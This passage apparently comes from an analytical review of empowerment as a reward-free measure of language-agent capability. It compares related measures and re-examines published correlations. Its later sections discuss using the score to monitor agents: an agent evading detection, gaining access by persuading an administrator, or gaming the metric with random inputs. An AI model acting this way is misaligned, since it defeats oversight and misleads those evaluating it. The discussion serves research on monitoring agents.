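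*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) is closer in subject, since it also tries to separate control from mere variety in an agent's output. Its experiments test whether an agent's final action depends on the decisive fact in its situation, and whether this dependence disappears when that fact is removed or scrambled. A model that makes many different invalid tool calls for no reason would do badly on this test, though its calls might give it a high empowerment score. But the test measures how the situation influences the action, while empowerment measures how the action influences later situations. A competent agent needs both kinds of influence, so the two measures could complement each other.

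Web agents have improved a great deal since Song and colleagues' tests. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the best results on WebArena rose from about 14% to 61.7% in roughly eighteen months. A specialised system achieved the 61.7% in 2025, and human performance is about 78%. Researchers could now study empowerment in agents with success rates well above zero.

Part of this improvement comes from the software around the model, or harness, which determines how the model sees a page, carries out its actions and recovers from errors. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of such systems, concludes that success on WebArena depends on both the model and the harness. When the Qwen3.5 models used the same browser interface, their results fell with each reduction in size from 27 billion to 2 billion parameters. Effective empowerment depends on the whole policy,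 which includes the harness, so GPT-4o might have a very different score in a better one. Each score in the table above therefore applies only to a particular combination of model and harness.

Newer versions of the benchmark would also make the rewards more trustworthy. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses WebArena-Verified, a version with audited tasks and reference answers, and grading programs that always give the same attempt the same score. Grading errors matter when agents have so few successes. On Reddit, three attempts wrongly marked as successes could account for o3's lead over GPT-4o.

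Another problem, which Kerboua and colleagues describe, is that the original benchmark keeps an agent's changes from one task when the next begins. If an agent deletes a product in one attempt, the same search can give a different result in the next. This would affect empowerment estimates as well as rewards, because some of the variation in later pages would come from earlier attempts rather than from the agent's current actions.

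Their successor to the benchmark resets every site before each task. It has 300 tasks, each from its own template, on 20 sites, and 96 of the tasks involve more than one site. The best agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, complete 62.3% of the tasks. The best agents with a simpler, general-purpose harness complete 30.3%. Agents on this benchmark therefore differ widely in performance, far above the level where the retail results broke down.

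Repeating the test there with at least ten agents would give much stronger evidence. With three agents, a perfect rank correlation can easily arise by chance, but with ten, a correlation stronger than about 0.65 in either direction would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Reporting success rates alongside discounted rewards would show whether empowerment predicts how often agents succeed or mainly how quickly. The version of EELMA that Song and colleagues tested reads only text, so it would need changes to handle the 79 tasks that depend on audio or video. The first test could avoid this by using only the other 221 tasks.

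## Other measures that need no task

Several other measures can score an agent without anyone grading its attempts, and some require little more than counting the states it visited. We can compare them using a lift with eight buttons in a four-floor building. Four of the buttons each take the lift to a different floor. The other four are faulty, and each sends it to a random floor.

One agent presses any of the eight buttons at random. Another receives an instruction before each press naming one of the four floors, each equally likely, and presses a button that leads there. This agent always ends up on the named floor, while the random agent would do so 25% of the time.

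In the table, A is the button the agent presses and S is the floor the lift goes to next. We look only one press ahead, because each press cancels the effect of the previous one. As with effective empowerment, we pool all the instructions.

| Measure | Formula | Random agent | Obedient agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action entropy | H(A) | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| Visitation entropy | H(S) | 2 bits | 2 bits |
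| State coverage | floors visited / all floors | 100% | 100% |
| Path occupancy, per press | H(A) + H(S given A) | 4 bits | 2 bits |
| Effective empowerment | H(S) − H(S given A) | 1 bit | 2 bits |

Action entropy, visitation entropy and state coverage are *diversity measures*. They describe how varied an agent's behaviour is, but not whether its actions caused the variety. Both agents visit every floor equally often, so they have the same visitation entropy and state coverage. Action entropy is higher for the random agent because that agent also presses the faulty buttons.

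Effective empowerment subtracts the uncertainty that remains once we know which button the agent pressed. For the random agent, that uncertainty averages 1 bit, because half of its presses lead to a random floor. But a random agent that pressed only the four working buttons would have 2 bits of effective empowerment, the same as the obedient agent, as in the example of the four doors.

### Learning how the lift works

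*Information gain* measures how much an agent's experience reveals about its environment. It is the amount by which the experience reduces the entropy of a belief about how the environment works.

Suppose someone who has never seen the lift thinks each button is equally likely to lead to floor 1, 2, 3 or 4, or to a random floor. That is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of uncertainty about each button. Enough records of the obedient agent would remove the uncertainty about the four working buttons, a gain of 9.3 bits. Enough records of the random agent would remove it for all eight buttons, a gain of 18.6 bits.

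The result depends on whose belief we use. If the obedient agent already knew the buttons, its own information gain would be zero. Unlike empowerment, information gain also falls as the agent becomes familiar with the lift. After a year of use, the agent has nothing left to learn from it.

Information gain and empowerment may still be related during learning, since an agent often has to learn how its environment works before it can control it. Massari, Biehl and colleagues tested this idea in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) by training agents in small grid worlds where the only reward came at the end of the task. One agent earned a bonus for sensor readings that were unlike its earlier ones, as a stand-in for information gain. Another earned a bonus when knowing its action improved a prediction of the next reading, as a stand-in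 for empowerment.

In a world with three connected rooms, agents with the novelty bonus solved the task after about 330,000 steps on average, compared with 670,000 for the empowerment bonus and 6.7 million without a bonus. In a world where the agent had to fetch a key, agents with the empowerment bonus were fastest, taking 210,000 steps compared with 280,000 for novelty. Each bonus can help an agent explore, but these experiments don't show whether novelty or empowerment indicates how capable a trained agent is.

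### Occupying as many paths as possible

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that animals try to keep their future as varied as possible, and that they seek food and other rewards only as a means to this end. An agent of this kind maximises

average of Σ γᵗ [ α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) ]

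The first entropy measures how unpredictable the agent's next action is, and the second how unpredictable the next state is once we know the action. Their weights, α and β, are both 1 in the table.

Path occupancy adds the uncertainty that remains after the agent has acted, while effective empowerment subtracts it. In the lift, each press of a faulty button therefore raises the random agent's path occupancy and lowers its empowerment. If β were 0, path occupancy would not include the randomness of the faulty buttons, but the random agent would still score higher, with 3 bits to 2.

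However, path occupancy doesn't always favour random behaviour, because an agent adds nothing to its total once it can no longer act. Suppose one of the faulty buttons stops the lift for good. The random agent will soon press that button, so with γ at 0.9 its total is 17.6 bits, compared with 20 bits for the obedient agent. With γ at 0.99, the difference is much larger, with 28 bits for the random agent and 200 for the obedient one.

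Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated this kind of trade-off in a world with four rooms, each with a small source of food. An agent that maximised path occupancy stored energy and visited all four rooms. An agent trained to collect food spent most of its time beside one source. A random walker ran out of energy before it got far.

When movements in one room were random, agents with β above zero were either attracted to the room or avoided it, depending on γ. One-step empowerment in such a room would be zero, because the agent's choice has no effect on where it goes next.

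Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also argue that empowerment-maximising agents tend to settle into predictable behaviour, like the agent that stays in the centre of the 5-by-5 grid. This is a reason to prefer path occupancy as an account of curiosity and play. But as an indicator of capability, path occupancy counts an agent's mistakes and the environment's noise as achievements, as long as the agent survives them.

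### Averaging over rewards

Another approach keeps reward in the definition but avoids choosing a particular task. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the *POWER* of a state as the reward that an ideal agent could earn from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [ V\*(s) − R(s) ]

V\*(s) is the highest expected discounted reward available from state s under the reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent did not choose its starting state, and the factor in front keeps the result on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

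Suppose each floor of the building has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. The highest of the four rewards averages 0.8. An ideal agent can reach the best floor with one press and stay there, so every floor has a POWER of 0.8. Like channel capacity, POWER is a property of the situation, so it is the same for both agents.

Turner and colleagues give two reasons to prefer POWER to empowerment in a Markov decision process. Empowerment depends on a horizon, and in some environments it keeps rising and falling as the horizon grows, so it doesn't converge to a long-run value. It can also fail to distinguish one choice from two. Suppose an agent passes through a black or a white room and then ends up in a red or a blue one. If its first choice settles both rooms, it has 1 bit of influence over each. If it can choose each room separately, it still has 1 bit over each, but it can now collect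 a reward from each pair of rooms, whichever rooms hold the rewards. POWER is higher in the second case under most reward distributions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that measuring empowerment over whole paths would also distinguish the two cases.

An ideal agent is a poor model of a real one. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but this doesn't give you the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, they therefore replace the ideal policy with the best one the agent knows for each reward function. In their example, an agent can reach five final states, but reaching two of them requires finding a single action among an astronomical number. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the agent's power is 0.5 when it acts at random, 0.75 when it knows how to reach the three easy states, and 0.83 when it knows how to reach all five.

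This version distinguishes the agents in the lift. If we always tell the obedient agent to go to the floor with the highest reward, it earns 0.8 on average, and the random agent earns 0.5. An agent that always goes to the floor after the named one, like the off-by-one agent at the four doors, earns 0.4, because it never goes to the best floor.

POWER can detect such errors because somebody has specified the rewards and told the agent about them. POWER also depends on which rewards are chosen. If only one state ever has a reward, that state has the highest POWER, even if the agent can never leave it. Capability-based power likewise depends on its list of goals.

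### Averaging over environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, go furthest in the opposite direction from empowerment. Instead of removing reward from the measure, they put a reward signal into every environment and average an agent's performance over all environments that a computer could simulate. An agent π has a *universal intelligence* of

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum is over environments μ, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ), the *Kolmogorov complexity*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

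Suppose two environments contain the lift and the instructions. One rewards the agent for going to the named floor and takes 20 bits to describe. The other rewards it for going to the floor after the named one and takes 22 bits, so it has a quarter of the weight. In the weighted average, an agent that always goes to the named floor earns 0.8, one that chooses floors at random earns 0.25, and one that always goes to the floor after the named one earns 0.2. Giving simpler environments more weight provides a reason to expect one pairing of instructions and floors over another, and empowerment provides no such reason.

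An agent that learned from its rewards could do well in both environments and would score higher than any of these three. This is why Legg and Hutter rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. Deep Blue gets a high reward in one complex environment, while the basic program can improve a little in many environments.

Universal intelligence is difficult to turn into a practical test because no program can calculate K for every environment, as Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. Legg and Hutter expect this effect to be small for reasonable languages, but a 10-bit difference in K changes an environment's weight by a factor of about 1,000.

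The weights are controversial too. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, as a justification for the formula. The measure is undefined without unequal weights, because infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight.

### Testing the measures on video games

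Researchers can calculate diversity, information gain and effective empowerment from records of an agent's behavior, and so check which of them correlates with reward. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, did this for three Atari games (Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge) and a Minecraft task in which the player collects wood.

The study used seven agents. One did nothing, one acted at random, and one learned from the game's score with PPO, a standard training algorithm. The other four used an exploration method, either ICM or RND, with or without the score. The study left out the two ICM agents in Minecraft, so there were 26 pairs of agent and game. The records cover 2.1 billion steps.

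Matusch and colleagues shrank every image to 8 by 8 pixels with four shades of grey so that they could count states, and treated identical small images as the same state. They measured empowerment as effective empowerment with a look-ahead of one step. *Input entropy* is the visitation entropy of the images. They also measured similarity to human play as the number of different images that both the agent and human players saw, divided by the number that either saw.

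| Measure | Correlation with similarity to human play | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | – |

Matusch and colleagues conclude that these measures may capture aspects of human behaviour that game scores miss. However, part of the agreement could come from how they measured similarity, because an agent that sees more images has higher input entropy and also more chances to see the ones that people saw.

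Input entropy and information gain had a correlation of 0.95, so they were nearly the same measure in these games. This is because the games are almost deterministic and Matusch and colleagues counted each new transition only once, so information gain mostly reflects how many different transitions an agent has seen.

Their experiment also includes a random agent, which Song and colleagues' tests of language models lack. In Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to hit a ball, the random agent had the highest empowerment of all seven agents, 0.58 bits, because almost every action moves the paddle. In Montezuma's Revenge, it had 0.19 bits, compared with 0.20 for the agent with by far the highest reward. In Minecraft, it had only 0.11 bits, compared with 0.42 for the agent with the highest reward. So a random agent's empowerment depends heavily on the environment, as the example of the door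 with a code suggested.

Including the agent that does nothing, by contrast, makes reward and empowerment look more closely related, because it has neither. Matusch and colleagues don't report correlations without this agent, but we can calculate them for the Atari games from their published values.

| Game | Empowerment and reward, all seven agents | Empowerment and reward, without the idle agent | Input entropy and reward, without the idle agent |
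|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.48 | −0.32 | 0.85 |
| Seaquest | 0.61 | 0.53 | −0.13 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.00 | −0.33 | −0.12 |

With only six agents per game, none of the correlations for empowerment is strong enough to rule out chance. They do suggest that the overall correlation of 0.41 comes largely from distinguishing agents that act from agents that don't. Input entropy did well in Breakout because a random player soon misses the ball and sees few different images, so seeing more varied images in that game is a sign of skill.

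Counting may also have distorted the comparison. In Breakout, the random agent's images were about as varied as 2,800 equally common ones, so it saw a typical image tens of thousands of times. The images seen by the agent with the highest reward were about as varied as 17 million equally common ones, so it saw a typical image only about six times over 100 million frames. Counting is unreliable with so few views, as it was with text, so the empowerment estimates for the best players may be less accurate than the estimate for the random agent.

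### Testing them on language-model agents

Song and colleagues made a similar comparison for language-model agents. They calculated empowerment and five simpler measures from the same records, then used rank correlations to compare each with discounted reward. For WebArena, they pooled 16 pairs of model and website, from four models and four websites. For τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, they pooled six pairs of model and domain, from three models and two domains.

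| Measure | τ-bench (6 pairs) | WebArena (16 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective empowerment | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Unique-state ratio | 0.60 | −0.38 |
| State coverage | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| Action entropy | −0.54 | 0.09 |
| Length of attempt | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Visitation entropy | −0.71 | 0.16 |

Empowerment has the highest positive correlation in both columns, and Song and colleagues conclude that it tracks capability where diversity measures fail to. They attribute the negative values on *τ-bench* mainly to invalid tool calls by the smaller models in the retail domain.

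The samples are too small to support this conclusion. If two measures were unrelated, 16 independent pairs would still give a rank correlation of at least 0.39 in either direction about 14% of the time, and six pairs would give one of at least 0.71 equally often. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the correlation would have to be at least about 0.50 with 16 pairs and 0.89 with six. No value in the table, positive or negative, reaches these levels, so the evidence for a negative correlation with visitation entropy is as weak as the evidence for a positive one with empowerment.

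A sample of 16 also leaves the true correlations uncertain. For empowerment on WebArena, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 0.7, which includes the 0.16 found for visitation entropy. It would usually take about 50 independent pairs to show that a correlation of 0.39 differs from zero, and it could take many more to show that one measure is better than another.

The pairs aren't independent either, since the same models appear on every site. Pooling also mixes differences between agents with differences between sites. On *τ-bench*, the models completed 28 to 34% of the airline tasks but only 3 to 7% of the retail tasks. If empowerment were also higher for every model in the airline domain, the pooled correlation would be 0.77 even if empowerment ranked the three models correctly there and in exactly the reverse order in retail. A high pooled correlation therefore doesn't mean that empowerment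 can be used to choose the better of two agents for a given job. Song and colleagues call the *τ-bench* values descriptive, because they combine a domain where empowerment worked with one where it didn't.

The unique-state ratio, presumably the share of visited states that are distinct, correlates with reward almost as strongly as empowerment does in both columns, but the sign changes between them. On WebArena, agents that returned to the same pages tended to earn more reward, while on *τ-bench* agents that repeated themselves tended to earn less. If this pattern is real, variety can be a sign of either skill or confusion, as it was in the video games, and a researcher would need some graded attempts to find out which.

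In the games Matusch and colleagues used, input entropy followed reward more closely than empowerment did. Here, empowerment followed reward more closely. The studies differ in their agents, environments, look-ahead and estimation methods, so we can't tell what caused the reversal. Neither gap is large enough to establish that one measure is generally better.

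## Scoring single actions where no reward is given

If an agent fails a task after 20 steps, a benchmark gives the whole attempt a single score of zero, which doesn't show which steps mattered. Effective empowerment is an average of scores for single actions, and those scores could help show which steps mattered.

### Valid and invalid moves

Song and colleagues first compared valid and invalid single moves in the Tower of Hanoi and Gridworld. Invalid moves, such as walking into a wall, break the game's rules and change nothing. Valid moves scored significantly higher on empowerment in both games (p < 0.001).

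The formula doesn't guarantee this, because staying in place is also an outcome. Suppose an agent in a hall enters the room on its left 45% of the time and the room on its right 45% of the time, and walks into a wall the other 10%. Once in a room, it stays there.

| Look-ahead | Entering a room | Walking into the wall |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 1.15 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Random, 10 steps on average | 1.02 | 0.23 |

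With a one-step look-ahead, walking into the wall has the higher score because the agent rarely does it and no other action leaves the agent in the hall. With the longer look-ahead, its score falls because the agent soon tries again and enters a room anyway.

The games therefore show that the score can distinguish actions with lasting effects from those without, but not that it can distinguish good moves from bad ones, since a move away from the goal is just as valid as a move towards it.

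### Logging in to the shop

In WebArena's Shopping Admin tasks, the agent normally starts logged in to the shop's control panel. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login for one experiment, so the agent had to find a page with the username and password, type both into the login form, and then do its usual task. WebArena gives no reward for logging in.

GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts (75%) when it could see its response from the previous step. It failed all 20 attempts without this memory, and GPT-4o mini failed all 182 attempts with memory. Song and colleagues conclude that logging in requires both memory and a capable model. Memory probably helps because the agent reads the password on one page and types it on another.

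They averaged the scores of login entries within each attempt, then across attempts. Valid entries scored 0.268 bits and invalid ones −0.094 (a negative value reflects errors in the estimate). For passwords, valid entries scored 0.154 bits and invalid ones −0.112, a significant difference. For usernames, the difference was 0.204 bits, which was not significant (p = 0.32). A difference at least that large would appear about a third of the time even if valid and invalid usernames had the same true score.

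Averaging over all entries, without grouping them by attempt, gives higher scores for valid entries and also shows how many entries of each kind there were:

| Entry | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Valid username | 458 | 0.448 bits |
| Invalid username | 22 | 0.170 |
| Valid password | 244 | 0.210 |
| Invalid password | 265 | −0.152 |

Valid entries score 0.49 bits more than invalid ones when usernames and passwords are combined, but only 0.28 bits more among usernames and 0.36 among passwords. The combined figure exaggerates the effect of validity because usernames generally score higher than passwords, and they make up 65% of the valid entries but only 8% of the invalid ones.

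Song and colleagues explain that the password matters more because the agent types it second. If the agent enters a correct username and then a wrong password, it still can't log in. The counts support this explanation. 95% of the usernames were valid but only 48% of the passwords were, so whether the agent logged in usually depended on the password. But with only 22 invalid usernames, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

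The explanation also doesn't account for valid usernames scoring twice as high as valid passwords. Typing the username may score higher because it shows that the agent has found the credentials and is about to log in, which makes its next steps predictable. The first step of the two-step walk earned credit for the second step in the same way.

### What the score could tell a monitor

Song and colleagues suggest using empowerment as a preliminary screen for dangerous actions, including during deployment, though they say high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is seeking power. A company monitoring its agents could instead write a list of dangerous actions, such as entering an administrator's password, but the list would miss anything the company hadn't thought of. Song and colleagues estimate that training EELMA for WebArena added about 5% to the cost of collecting the records.

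The login experiment is only a first step towards such a screen, because Song and colleagues compared averages for entries they had already sorted into valid and invalid. They don't report how many logins a monitor would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. A threshold low enough to catch most logins might also flag many ordinary clicks, since GPT-4o averaged 0.455 bits per step on the ordinary Shopping Admin site, more than the valid login entries averaged on the modified site. However, the two sets of scores may not be directly comparable.

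An agent that always logs in correctly would be even harder to detect, because an action that never varies scores zero. If the agent enters the correct password with probability p, that action can score at most log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1.06 bits when p is 48% and 0.01 bits when p is 99%. A monitor could avoid this problem by comparing the agent's action with the actions of a range of other agents in the same state, though Song and colleagues didn't test this.

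An action can also score high whether it increases or reduces the agent's options. Suppose an agent's next action will either open the control panel or lock its account for good, with equal probability. Both actions score 1 bit because both determine which state the agent ends up in. A monitor could detect a gain in access by comparing the empowerment of the states before and after the action. State scores reflected the available options in the Tower of Hanoi, where positions with the disks spread over several rods scored higher than those with all the disks on one rod.

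Another difficulty is that EELMA calculates the score from a later observation, which doesn't exist yet when the agent acts. A monitor would have to wait for the consequences or predict them from earlier records. Waiting may be acceptable for reviewing logs, but a monitor that waits would be too late to stop an agent from logging in.

Even a perfect estimate couldn't distinguish authorised access from unauthorised access. A password opens the same pages whether the owner supplied it or the agent stole it. Song and colleagues present the experiment as a way to detect agents "accessing more resources than intended", but their agents had to log in to do their tasks. The instructions for WebArena agents printed in the paper include the address of the credentials page. The experiment therefore tests whether the score responds to access. A monitor would still need a record of what each agent is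 allowed to do, as it would to judge Qwen's visits to the real Reddit.

### Influence through other people

A monitor could also miss indirect influence, which Song and colleagues list among the limits of empowerment. Suppose an agent writes to an administrator and persuades her to give it more access next week. Her decision doesn't appear on any page that the agent reads, so EELMA can't measure the message's influence on her until she acts. If the attempt has ended by then, the message's score won't reflect its most important effect, the added access.

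The look-ahead can also be too short. With γ at 0.9, only about 0.5% of the sampled observations are more than 50 steps away, so an effect that takes longer than that to appear would hardly change the score, even if the records include it.

This is partly a limit of the records rather than the definition. If the state included the administrator's beliefs, changing her mind would count as influence immediately. Some influence on people also appears in text that the agent sees, such as a customer's reply in a service conversation. But the score would not show whether the agent informed or deceived the customer, because it measures only how much the reply depends on what the agent wrote.

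### When the score becomes the target

In all these experiments, the agents had no incentive to raise their scores. Song and colleagues warn that optimising for empowerment can encourage agents to game the metric or explore unsafely. They recommend using the metric alongside measures of task success and explicit safety checks. But they call training language-model agents with EELMA a promising direction for future work.

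An agent could game the score. Suppose a page has a notes field whose contents stay visible. An agent that types a random number from 000 to 999 there gets log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, for that action, compared with a highest average of 0.71 bits per step in the WebArena experiments. The measurement is correct, because the agent does influence what it sees later, but the score no longer indicates what else the agent can do. An agent trained to raise its score could also learn to exploit errors in EELMA, because it would receive the same reward for raising the estimate whether or not its influence had increased.

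Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that rewarding a system for its score on a measure corrupts the measure. They therefore recommend the lower bound on goal revelation that they calculate from success rates for monitoring but not for training. They also don't claim that empowerment, goal revelation or capability-based power is a safe objective by itself.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained programming assistants to increase the programmer's empowerment rather than the assistant's. They reason that writing predictable code gives a programmer little influence over the finished program, so an assistant should write that code and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

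To find those places, they cut existing programs off at random points. A language model then estimated how likely the rest of each program was, and they kept the longest continuation whose probability was above a threshold. They trained the assistant to suggest exactly that continuation.

In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to an untrained one limited to short suggestions. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other's. In tests with a language model playing the programmer, the model's success rate on difficult problems was on average 192% higher with assistants trained this way than with assistants trained to suggest a fixed amount of code.

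These results support the training method, but they don't show that empowerment remains a valid measure when it is the target. Ellis and colleagues never measured whether the programmers' empowerment increased. The assistant also had little opportunity to game the score, because Ellis and colleagues used a fixed model to select all the training examples in advance. An assistant rewarded for each increase in estimated empowerment could learn to influence the estimate. Judging the assistant by success rates and user preferences was sensible, since neither was used to select the examples. Ellis and colleagues also warn that an assistant trained to increase its own empowerment would become a general power-seeking agent.

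Even if the score remains accurate for one person, it can miss effects on others. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants in 5-by-5 grids to increase a user's effective empowerment while a bystander pursued their own goals (*When Assisting One Disempowers Another*). In 27 to 56% of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do, the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them stopped on the bystander's goal and stayed there.

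The percentages are hard to interpret on their own because, by Yang and colleagues' definition, any decrease counts, however small. If they applied this definition literally, an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander would lower the estimate in about half the layouts by chance. The blocked goal is clearer evidence because it shows how helping one person can harm another.

How the assistant calculates empowerment can also affect what it learns to do. In one version, the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps. Assistants trained to help with the user's inferred goal lowered the bystander's empowerment in 96% of layouts, compared with 27% for those trained on the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistants trained on empowerment had less reason to freeze the bystander because they calculated empowerment as if the bystander moved at random.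 If this is right, the lower rate depends on that assumption as well as on the objective.

Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where helping only the user had harmed the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. They weighted both people equally, but note that there is no correct answer about whom to prioritise. Heitzig and Potham instead use axioms to derive a rule for combining different people's power. Either approach requires a designer to decide whose influence counts and how much, which the single-agent empowerment formula does not specify.
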